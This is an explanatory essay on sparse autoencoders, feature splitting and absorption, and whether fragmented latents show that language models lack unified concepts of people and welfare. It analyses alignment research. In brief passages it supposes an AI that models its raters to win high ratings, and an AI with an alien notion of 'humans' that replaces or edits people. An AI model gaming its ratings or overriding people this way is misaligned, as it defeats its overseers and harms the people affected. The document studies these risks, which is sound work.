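# Feature splitting and absorption as evidence against unified concepts of people and welfare in language models

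## How sparse autoencoders break a model's activity into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, using a few active units from a very large set. Each unit is called a *latent*. Researchers examine the text that activates each latent and give the latent a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "French text", to build a list of things the language model seems to represent.

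The latents that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend on its size. A small SAE may have one latent for punctuation, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Latents for people, emotions and harm can split in the same way, and there the splitting matters more. If a model has one concept of a person, or of what is good and bad for someone, developers can hope to monitor it in one place and to see good behaviour carry over from one kind of person to the next. That behaviour may not extend beyond the cases that training covered if the model has only a patchwork of narrower concepts. Some people read the split latents in large SAEs as signs of such a patchwork.

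### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation*. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained on children's stories that has 768 numbers per token; large models have thousands. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

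Most work on SAEs assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. The field calls this the linear representation hypothesis, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for an input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which the input has property $j$ (such as being in French or mentioning a dog), and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. The activation for a French sentence about a dog combines the French direction, the dog direction, and the directions for the sentence's other properties. A *feature* is a property that the model represents, whether or not any latent captures it.

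If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, an activation of 768 numbers could represent only 768 features. In *superposition*, the model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single number represents two features, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each $f$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A positive $h$ means the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means the second is. Reading the sign this way fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, that happens on one input in ten thousand, and this method recovers about 99% of the variance in each feature. The best linear method recovers half, however rare the features are.

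Three features also fit in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. When only one is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the exact strengths. When all three are present equally, they sum to zero, and the activation is the same as if none were present. So superposition works because most features are absent from most text. One drawback is that individual neurons become hard to interpret, since a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features.

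### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time the mid-sized language model of the AI company Anthropic. In their design the encoder computes how active each latent $i$ is on an activation $x$:

$$z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

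ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either silent or active to some positive degree. The weights $W^{enc}_i$ act as a template, and the bias $b^{enc}_i$ sets how well the activation has to match it. The decoder then adds up the contributions of the active latents:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the latent's *decoder direction*. When the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, the latent for the bridge adds this fixed vector to the reconstruction, scaled by how active the latent is. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so the conditions that activate a latent need not match the content it adds.

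Training adjusts all these weights to lower the loss, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\right]$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ measures reconstruction error. The sum after it penalizes activity, which favors reconstructions that use few latents and activate them only weakly. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The sum includes the length $\lVert d_i\rVert$ because training could otherwise shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ most active latents on each token.

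The loss does not reward matching the model's own features. Researchers hope that an accurate description with few parts will use those features anyway, because the features are themselves sparse.

The *width*, or dictionary size, of an SAE is its number of latents. The three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one token, and it was below 300 for all three. Width can overstate how many latents an SAE uses. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest did not activate over a sample of ten million tokens. The largest SAE therefore had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that activated in the sample.

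### Checking what a latent responds to and what it does

A latent's label usually comes from the passages on which it is most active. Reading those passages checks *precision*, the share of the latent's activations in which the concept is present, but not *recall*, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent is active. Suppose a text has 100 words that start with S, and a latent is active on 80 words, 76 of which start with S. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 76%, but someone who reads only its strongest examples won't see the 24 S words it missed.

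Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model grade about a thousand activations for each of four latents, and the strong activations fitted the labels well. They had more trouble measuring recall. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) measured both precision and recall, using latents for the first letter of a word in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. Which cases a latent covers therefore depends partly on a setting chosen by the SAE's makers.

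Researchers need another way to tell where the concept is present to find the misses. One way is to use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to identify a named property. Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts that ask for the first letter of a word, recorded the activation at that word, and trained probes to predict the letter. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. No SAE had first-letter latents that did as well as the probes.

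A probe can read out information that the model never uses. Shi and colleagues note that probes can read many properties even from networks with random, untrained weights. A poor probe score also doesn't prove that a feature is absent. In the example of two features encoded in one number, a linear probe would miss half the variance of a feature that a nonlinear method recovers almost perfectly.

*Ablation* tests whether a model uses a latent or a direction. Researchers remove it from the activations and see what changes in the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Wes Gurnee and colleagues on single neurons that detect French text. Removing such a neuron raised the prediction error of a 70-million-parameter model by 8%, but that of a 6.9-billion-parameter model by only 0.2%. A neuron that detects a feature cleanly may therefore contribute very little to a model's predictions.

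*Steering* adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports an example using latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces a model's computation as well as its activations. Two latents that both appeared to represent green were active on the same token when the model had to name the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red. Suppressing the other had no effect on that answer, but when the researchers asked for green's hex code, which web pages use to specify a colour, it changed the answer to the code for blue. The researchers describe the post as preliminary, but one example is enough to show that latents with the same apparent meaning can have different roles. Someone who finds a dozen latents for "person" therefore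 cannot assume that they are duplicates.

### Latents are not features

Shi and colleagues call the units of an SAE "latents" because whether each one matches a feature of the model is an open question. Much of the literature, including Templeton and colleagues and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, loosely calls the units themselves "features". A sentence like "the harm feature split in two" can then mean that a larger SAE has two latents where a smaller one had one, or that the language model has two concepts of harm and no general one. Comparing the SAEs establishes only the first.

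An SAE's latents can correspond very poorly to the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial data whose true features they knew. The SAEs explained around 71% of the variance, yet three of the four kinds recovered only 7–9% of the features. On activations from real models, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

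I would not conclude from this that SAEs find nothing, and Shi and colleagues don't either.

Their survey treats these results as evidence against particular scores, and points to a stricter test that distinguishes trained directions from random ones. In that test, the model has to work out who receives something in a sentence, and editing just two latents must have the same effect as swapping in the activation from a different sentence.

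The survey also sorts claims about a feature into six levels:

1. Representation: some reader of the activations predicts the property better than a guess that ignores them.
2. Accessibility: a stated kind of reader, such as a linear probe, does so to a stated accuracy.
3. Identification: a method has recovered the feature's own direction.
4. Substitution: the model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
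5. Causal use: ablation or steering changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. Faithfulness: the account predicts the results of changes that played no part in building it.

A good probe supports a claim at level 1 or 2. A latent with a convincing label does not by itself support a claim at level 3. The claim that a model has a unified concept of a person, which it uses across varied cases, requires level 5 evidence from each kind of case.

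### The standing of SAEs in 2026

Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled since 2023 and 2024. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations from 2025. In one, with 113 classification tasks, probes on SAE latents did no better than probes on the raw activations. In the other, with 500 concepts, simple methods beat the SAE at detecting a concept, and prompting or fine-tuning beat it at steering the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by making SAE research a lower priority.

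Peng and colleagues argue that these failures all concern concepts the researcher named in advance, and that SAEs are still good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. "Person" and "harm" can be named in advance, so if Peng and colleagues are right, an SAE is a weak tool for deciding whether a model represents them. It may well still show unexpected ways the model divides them up.

SAEs are still used in practice. Anthropic used SAE latents as one of several tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers take transcripts of worrying behaviour, look for important active latents, such as ones for distress, and then use these as probes on other transcripts or trace their influence on the output. The volume of latent activations is a nuisance, since even a short transcript can produce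 thousands to millions of them, and many concern syntax or particular words.

### Splitting and absorption

In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller SAE. In the punctuation example from Bussmann and colleagues, the larger SAE has latents for commas, full stops and question marks but no longer has one for punctuation marks in general, even though the language model is the same. Bussmann and colleagues add that the decoder direction of each narrow latent still contains the general direction, since every comma is a punctuation mark.

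*Feature absorption* happens when a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent carries the general content there. For example, a latent for female names might fire on "Mary", "Jane" and "Sarah" but not on "Lily", which has its own latent. Chanin and colleagues coined the term and attribute the effect to the pressure for sparsity, which favours one active latent over two.

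Feature splitting and feature absorption both describe what happens to latents, despite the word "feature" in their names. Splitting is fairly easy to see, and Chanin and colleagues do not always consider it a problem, since separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L are still easy to find and understand. Absorption is easier to miss because the general latent is still in the dictionary and its strongest examples still fit its label, even though its recall has dropped.

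## What fragmented features are said to show about people and welfare

How much a split or absorbed latent matters depends on what one expected to find. Many people who expect a single concept of a person rely on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the claim that many different learners trained on the same world arrive at similar high-level concepts. If that is true of "person", a language model should have a concept of a person much like ours, and a large SAE with dozens of narrow latents for people but no general one looks like evidence against the hypothesis.

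### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It starts from the observation that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the gearbox will do. Balls bouncing around in a box soon lose all trace of where they started, and only their number, their total energy and the volume of the box remain useful. If $X$ is the full state of a thing and $Y$ is anything distant from it, a good abstraction is a short summary $f(X)$ for which

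$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X))$$

Once you know the summary, the other details of $X$ hardly improve your prediction of $Y$.

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, *abstractability*, is that such short summaries exist for most physical systems. The second, *human-compatibility*, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, *convergence*, is that a wide variety of minds and machines learn and use roughly the same ones. Evidence from SAEs bears mainly on convergence, since it concerns what a particular network has learned. Critiques such as *Abstractions are not Natural* reject convergence.

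An earlier post by Wentworth, *Alignment By Default* (2020), applies the idea to people. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about trees, but "tree" has no simple location in it. In neural networks trained for prediction, "tree" does have a simple location, sometimes a single neuron or direction. Wentworth attributes this to limited capacity, since a network that can't represent every detail has to use summaries. "Human" should be a natural abstraction for the same reason. Human values are a less certain case because they are properties of humans, much as branching patterns are properties of trees. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will represent human values simply.

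So the hypothesis supports a shared concept of a person better than a shared concept of welfare. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related distinction in a reply to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He would not be surprised to find recognizable thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects much larger differences in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one example, because a system that experiences nothing like effort may have no such category. Another commenter points out that happiness and pain, which make up a large part of what people value, are also reflective.

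Representing pain and effort may still help a language model predict what people will write next, because people constantly describe both in the text it learns from. A third commenter argues more generally that predicting human behaviour depends on what goes on inside humans, so an efficient predictor should represent it.

### The hope for care

*Alignment By Default* describes how a good concept of human values could lead to good behaviour. Developers first train a system to predict, and it forms a simple representation of what people value. They then train it on examples or ratings of what people want. This data is only a proxy for human values, but using the representation it already has may be the easiest way for the system to score well. Wentworth gave the second stage a 10–20% chance of working if the first one does, and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term.

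A more modest hope is that an AI will inherit a little care for people without sharing all their values. Even a tiny share of a very powerful AI's resources could give humans a good life. This hope also depends on the AI's concepts, because the AI has to care about actual people. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth says that if natural abstraction failed badly, an AI that wanted to keep humans around would have its own alien idea of "humans", and would readily replace us with something that fitted that idea and needed fewer resources. Wentworth puts a 10–20% probability on Yudkowsky being basically right to reject natural abstraction.

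### The argument from fragments

The objection to these hopes has four steps:

1. The latents of an SAE reveal the units in which a language model represents things.
2. Latents for people, emotions and harm fragment as SAEs grow.
3. So the model has no unified concept of a person, an emotion or harm.
4. So care has no single target in the model to attach to.

Step 1 needs something close to the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that a model's whole computation consists of features represented as directions. Researchers often add that each direction has a single meaning a human can understand. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) distinguishes this hypothesis from the weaker, well-supported claim that models represent many features as directions. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, later wrote that the post's title should have been more confident,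 and that one objection was probably always fatal to versions that give each direction its own meaning. The objection is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept.

Direct evidence against step 1 also comes from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025). In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they compared SAEs of several widths and concluded that no single width gives a complete list of basic units.

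Step 3 would be doubtful even if the first two steps were true. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether a network should represent greyhounds with a separate feature or with a variation on its dog feature. Facts about dogs don't answer these questions. A dictionary could have a latent for every breed and none for dogs in general, even if the model represents every breed as a kind of dog.

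### What "unified" can mean

A concept can be unified in at least three senses, and fragmented latents count against them to different degrees.

In the simplest case, *one direction*, the model adds the same vector to its activation whenever a person is present, whether that person is a nurse, a child or a character in a novel. Other directions distinguish the nurse from the child. If the model has and uses the general vector, its concept of a person is unified, even if a large SAE has many latents for particular kinds of people.

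A concept can also occupy *one shared region of several dimensions*. Leask and colleagues mention that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, represents the days of the week in a cycle. The day is one feature with seven values, and no single direction can represent it. An SAE has trouble with such a feature because each latent adds only one direction. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. With $m$ latents spaced evenly around the circle, the worst squared error is

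$$\sin^2(\pi/m)$$

With one latent active at a time, four latents give an error of 0.5, and it takes 32 to bring the error below 0.01. If the SAE may use two latents at once, three latents 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly. The model's feature is the same in both cases, and it splits into 32 pieces rather than 3 because of the limit on active latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves more generally that splitting is unavoidable if the reconstruction has to be accurate and fewer latents may be active together than the feature has dimensions.

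The third sense is *one role in behaviour served by several parts*. Smith takes the idea of a tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program can move its knights legally without an explicit statement of how knights move, because a collection of circuits and heuristics together produces legal moves. Similarly, a model might treat everyone it reads about as a person even if one mechanism responds to names, another responds to descriptions of suffering, and the two have no common part. Such a scattered representation isn't a unified concept in the sense that requires a shared representation, but it may serve the same role in behaviour.

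A split in a broad latent is some evidence against the first sense, but only if step 1 holds. Such a split would be expected if the concept is a region of several dimensions, and it does not show whether the parts serve one role.

### Does care need a single target?

Step 4 assumes that care requires a single representation of people. A model could have separate representations for relatives, customers and people in the news. If training has linked each of these to considerate behaviour, the model will be considerate to all three groups, and a common representation would add nothing in those cases.

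Fragmented features cause trouble in cases that training left out. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that does arithmetic with one mechanism in calculus problems and another in physics problems. If it learns a better method in calculus, its arithmetic in physics doesn't improve. Likewise, if developers correct the way a model treats customers, the correction may not change how it treats a refugee or a patient in a coma.

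Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of failure differ. Suppose ten separate representations each cover a tenth of all people, and training has an independent 95% chance of linking each one to care. The chance that it links all ten is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Suppose a model has ten separate representations, each covering different people and each with an independent 95% chance of working. The chance that everyone is covered is then about 60%, compared with 95% for a single shared representation. The expected share of people covered is 95% either way, but the separate representations have a 40% chance of leaving some people out, while the shared one has a 5% chance of leaving everyone out. Leaving everyone out is much worse, though developers would probably notice it sooner because it would show up in almost any test. In a real model, the chances are unlikely to be fully independent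 because the same training affects all ten representations, which narrows the gap between 60% and 95%.

A scattered concept is also harder to specify, but perhaps not by much. Wentworth's story describes an extreme case, in which nobody can translate human concepts into the alien AI's own. Wentworth says the realistic worry is that the translation would be very long, so developers would need great precision to instil it. A concept split into ten recognizable pieces takes longer to specify than a concept in one piece, but it is far easier to specify than a concept nobody could translate.

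An AI with a unified concept of people could still pursue the wrong goal. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ways an AI could care about people with terrible results. It might count all life forms nearly equally as "people" and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might preserve humans but edit them to suit its other preferences, as a conservationist might remove agonizing parasites from nature. The page offers these as illustrations, not predictions. In both cases, the AI's concept of a person could be unified. The first AI's concept is too broad, while the second AI may understand exactly what humans are and prefer a different version.

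*Alignment By Default* describes another way to go wrong. The ratings that developers collect are not the same as what people value, and a system may do better by modelling the raters. Wentworth's plan works only if the data is good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn how developers collected it. Such data may not exist. A unified concept of welfare does not solve this problem, because a system with that concept could still aim at high ratings.

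So step 4 is false as stated, but a weaker claim holds. If a model's concept of a person is scattered, the care it learns for some kinds of people is less likely to extend to others. That would still be a serious problem, particularly for people who rarely appear in training data.

### The comparison with human concepts

Human concepts may be fragmented as well. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argued in 2006 that anger, fear and sadness are not natural kinds, which are categories whose members share an underlying nature, as samples of gold do. In her view, instances of anger vary widely in facial expression, bodily response and brain activity, and people group them using learned concepts. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp replied that stimulating specific regions deep in the mammalian brain produces coherent rage or fear. Carroll Izard, another critic, defended a small set of basic emotions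 as natural kinds, but distinguished them from the mixtures of feeling and learned thought that make up much of adult emotional life.

The philosopher Edouard Machery makes a similar case about concepts, rather than emotions themselves, in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). He argues that a person usually has several bodies of knowledge about a category such as dogs: a prototype that lists typical features, a store of remembered dogs, and a rough theory of what makes something a dog. The mind uses them in different tasks, and they have so little in common that Machery wants psychologists to stop using the word "concept" for all of them.

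Even if Barrett and Machery are both right, people still comfort frightened friends, whether they recognize the fear from a face, from a memory of a similar day or from knowing what happened. People have always cared for one another without first answering these questions. Care also fails for reasons that have little to do with the concept of a person, since people who know that foreigners are human have often treated them cruelly.

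The comparison with human concepts is limited. The human mind can combine its separate bodies of knowledge, which may be why their fragmentation does so little harm. For example, someone who assumes a silent patient isn't in pain, because the patient doesn't fit their prototype of a person in pain, can correct the mistake by thinking about the patient's injuries. A list of latents can't establish whether a language model does the same with its own fragments, because that depends on how they interact.

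### Four explanations of fragmentation

If a latent for people splits into many as an SAE grows, there are at least four possible explanations.

The fragments may be artifacts of how the SAE is trained. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, but each description uses two of them. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one at a time, so the pressure for sparsity favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". Other fragments have no obvious meaning. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs on a task in which one attribute, the order of two names in a sentence, has just two values. The SAEs used ten or more latents for a single value, and each latent was active on a small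 group of examples with nothing obvious in common. Using simpler artificial data from two round clusters, they also showed that an SAE with enough randomly chosen latents can reach a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cluster, and that more data does not remove this advantage.

The model may represent a real hierarchy, with people in general as the parent category of nurses, children and soldiers, while the SAE keeps only the narrow latents. In that case the subtypes are real, and the missing parent is a fault of the dictionary. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that splitting probably doesn't show that neural networks fail to encode hierarchies, because this kind of dictionary training inevitably splits a hierarchy even when the network has one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that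 the loss can matter a great deal, because the general category without a latent may be the one that affects the model's behaviour.

The concept may be a **feature manifold**, meaning that it varies continuously in several dimensions, like the position on the circle, and the latents may be pieces of one curve or surface. For example, a model could represent people's age and their closeness to the speaker as matters of degree. Tools built for such features can split them too. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines a method that replaces single latents with blocks of several dimensions. When a manifold split, it almost always split into exactly two blocks at nearly right angles to each other. Both blocks began to specialize in the manifold at about the same point in training and then moved apart. They would have reconstructed it best by being active together, but the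 training discouraged this, so they were active together only a little more often than chance and could easily be mistaken for two unrelated features.

The model may have several separate representations of a concept, with no common part. Kumar and colleagues make the best-known case that ordinary training produces this, and call the result a "fractured entangled representation". They compared small networks that each draw a single image, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The others learned to draw the same images by gradient descent, the usual training method. The outputs matched, but pictures of what each neuron computed showed that the Picbreeder networks built the image from reusable parts, while the conventionally trained ones built it from disorganized and redundant pieces. Changing single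 weights also varied the underlying concepts far more cleanly in the Picbreeder networks.

A network that draws one skull is very different from a language model trained on a large share of human writing, and Kumar and colleagues call their domain a toy one. People appear in so many settings in that writing that a shared concept of them may save a language model a lot of capacity. Still, a follow-up paper, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), gives a general reason to take the worry seriously. It argues that unified representations are rare among all those that solve a given problem, so training is unlikely to produce one without some pressure to do so. Wentworth argues that limited capacity provides such pressure. The two views differ mainly on how strong that pressure is in a large model.

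The explanations predict different results when researchers change the SAE or the text they test it on. In the table, the language model stays the same, and "new seed" means that only the random starting point of the SAE's training changes.

| Explanation | Greater width | New training objective | New seed | New test context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary artifact | Splitting continues with no natural end, and some pieces have no clear meaning | Pieces merge or their boundaries move | Many boundaries move, though some may recur | Latents fit badly while the model still handles the concept well |
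| Hierarchy with a shared parent | Pieces follow recognizable subtypes, and their decoder directions keep a common part | An objective that protects general latents recovers the parent | The subtypes and the common part recur | The common part responds to unfamiliar kinds of people and affects behaviour towards them |
| Feature manifold | More pieces cover the same region, without adding dimensions | Groups of latents cover the region with far fewer pieces | Pieces move, but the region they cover stays the same | New cases fall in the same region, and behaviour changes gradually across it |
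| Scattered representation | No common part that the model uses appears at any width | Pieces stay separate in their effects on the model | The same separate pieces recur | What the model learned for one kind of person fails to carry over to others |

Changing an SAE's width is the least useful way to distinguish the four explanations, because all of them predict more latents in a larger SAE. Yet this is the change that usually prompts the argument from fragments. Dorrell shows that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, every distinct direction in the data gets its own latent, whatever the network's concepts are.

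Changing the training objective is more informative. *C²R* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to objectives that evaluate each activation separately, and reports that penalizing inconsistency across examples reduces both without worsening reconstruction. There would be no reason to expect this if the model's representation were scattered. But an objective that rewards general latents could produce one that the model never uses, so researchers still need to test whether a recovered parent latent affects the model.

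Results across seeds are easy to misread. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) suggests that if some features are nonlinear, SAEs with different seeds may split them into different directions. Latents that change with the seed could therefore reflect either a manifold or an artifact. Latents that stay stable across seeds also need not be the model's own units. Makelov and colleagues found that their meaningless pieces were more alike across training runs than chance would predict, so some biases of the method seem to repeat.

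The test context matters most when the concept is care, because the worry is about people whom training didn't cover. But an SAE can fail in a new context even when the model doesn't. Dorrell derived conditions that the latents of a well-trained SAE must meet, and found that real SAEs met them on their own training data but increasingly failed to as the test data became less similar to that data. If a "person" latent doesn't activate on medical records, the researcher has to check whether the model itself still treats the patients as people. One way is to remove what the latents for children and soldiers have in common and see whether the model's answers about the patients also change.

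## Tracing one concept through dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers who claim that a concept has fragmented usually compare two SAEs of different widths, trained on the same language model, and judge that several latents in the wider one correspond to a single latent in the narrower one. Each SAE is trained from scratch, so latent 500 in one dictionary has no connection to latent 500 in the other. Researchers therefore have to infer which latents correspond, and their choice of method affects how fragmented the concept looks.

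### Matching latents by direction and by firing

The most common method compares decoder directions. The cosine similarity of two directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ is

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two latents is 1 when their directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For each latent in the wide SAE, the researcher finds the most similar latent in the narrow one and accepts the match if the similarity is above a threshold. Bussmann and Leask set this threshold at 0.7 in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

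This threshold can classify two latents as unrelated even when they share a direction. Suppose the narrow SAE has a latent for people with direction $g$, and the wide SAE has a latent for nurses with direction $a\,g + b\,s$, where $s$ is specific to nurses and at right angles to $g$. If $g$ and $s$ both have length 1, the similarity between the two latents is $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. When $a = b$, the similarity is 0.71, and the nurse latent just barely counts as a match. When $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.8$, the similarity is 0.6, and the nurse latent counts as unrelated to the person latent, although 36% of its squared length lies along $g$.

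Researchers can also compare when the latents fire. Suppose a narrow SAE's latent for San Francisco fires on 1,000 tokens, and a wide SAE's latent for Alcatraz fires on 50, of which 48 are among the 1,000. The San Francisco latent fires on almost every token where the Alcatraz latent does, but the Alcatraz latent fires on only about 5% of the San Francisco latent's tokens, as one would expect of a whole and its part. Leask and colleagues found that this comparison largely agrees with decoder similarity for a pair of GPT-2 SAEs. Where decoder similarity was above 0.5, it accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents fired. Most studies therefore use decoder similarity, which takes much less computation, though less similar pairs still need a direct comparison of when they fire.

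### Counting the pieces with k-sparse probes

A *k-sparse probe* is a classifier that may use only $k$ latents. It needs labelled examples but only one SAE, so a researcher can count the pieces of a concept separately at each width. Chanin and colleagues first trained a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. They kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights and trained an ordinary probe on those alone, for each $k$ from 1 to 15. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

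$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A latent with 95% precision and 76% recall has an F1 of 0.84. Adding a second latent to the probe raises the score if the two divide the concept between them, but hardly helps if the first already covers it well. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever F1 rises by more than 0.03 as the probe goes from $k$ to $k+1$ latents.

Chanin and colleagues use the example of the letter L in an SAE with about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on those that start with an uppercase "L". F1 jumps for L when the probe may use two latents instead of one, but barely changes for N. They chose a threshold of 0.03 after inspecting cases like L, where splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

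One can work out how large a piece has to be to reach the threshold. If the first latent covers a share $s$ of the cases with no false alarms, and the second covers the rest, the jump is

$$1 - \frac{2s}{1+s} = \frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

An even split gives a jump of 0.33. A jump of 0.03 corresponds to $s \approx 0.94$, so the second latent has to cover about 6% of the cases for the split to be counted. If the concept is "person" and a separate latent fires on patients in a coma, who make up 2% of the people in the test set, F1 rises by only 0.01 and the split isn't counted. It would be counted in a test set with as many coma patients as customers.

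The number of splits also depends on L0. Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter in SAEs with fewer active latents. If two SAEs differ in both width and L0, we can't tell from comparing them which difference caused a split.

### From base64 to San Francisco

Researchers at Anthropic first described feature splitting in 2023, in a language model with a single layer. One of their examples, which Leask and colleagues recount, is base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A small SAE had one latent for base64, while a larger SAE had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The Anthropic researchers conjectured that a large enough dictionary might arrive at a set of "true features", after which the splitting would presumably end.

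Templeton and colleagues looked for splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet a year later. Their SAE with 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, the 4-million SAE had two, and the 34-million SAE had eleven. Excluding latents that never fired, the three SAEs had about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million latents, so the number for San Francisco grew roughly in proportion to the number that fired. One city can't establish a rule, but this example suggests that the number of latents found for a concept reflects the size of the SAE at least as much as it reflects the model.

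Larger SAEs also gained latents that had not split from anything. For example, the 4-million and 34-million SAEs had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one.

Concepts that appeared more often in the text were much more likely to have their own latent. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. This threshold is somewhat rarer than once per million tokens for the smallest SAE and once per 12 million for the largest. If the same holds for people, a kind of person who appears once per five million tokens would probably lack their own latent in the two smaller SAEs but have one in the largest.

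A model can have a concept even when the SAE has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Several general latents can jointly specify something that has no latent of its own. In their example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

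### Stitching: new information or a finer division

San Francisco and the earthquakes illustrate two things that an SAE can do with extra latents: divide old material more finely, or capture material that the narrow SAE missed. Leask and colleagues separate the two with a method called *stitching*, which inserts latents from one SAE into another and measures the change in reconstruction error. If $S$ is a set of latents from the small SAE and $L$ a set from the large one, the stitched reconstruction is

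$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in L} z'_j(x)\, d'_j$$

where $b$ is a weighted average of the two SAEs' decoder biases. Suppose the small SAE already adds a general person direction to an activation. Inserting a nurse latent that contains the same direction adds it twice, and the error tends to rise. Inserting a latent for something the small SAE lacked makes the error fall.

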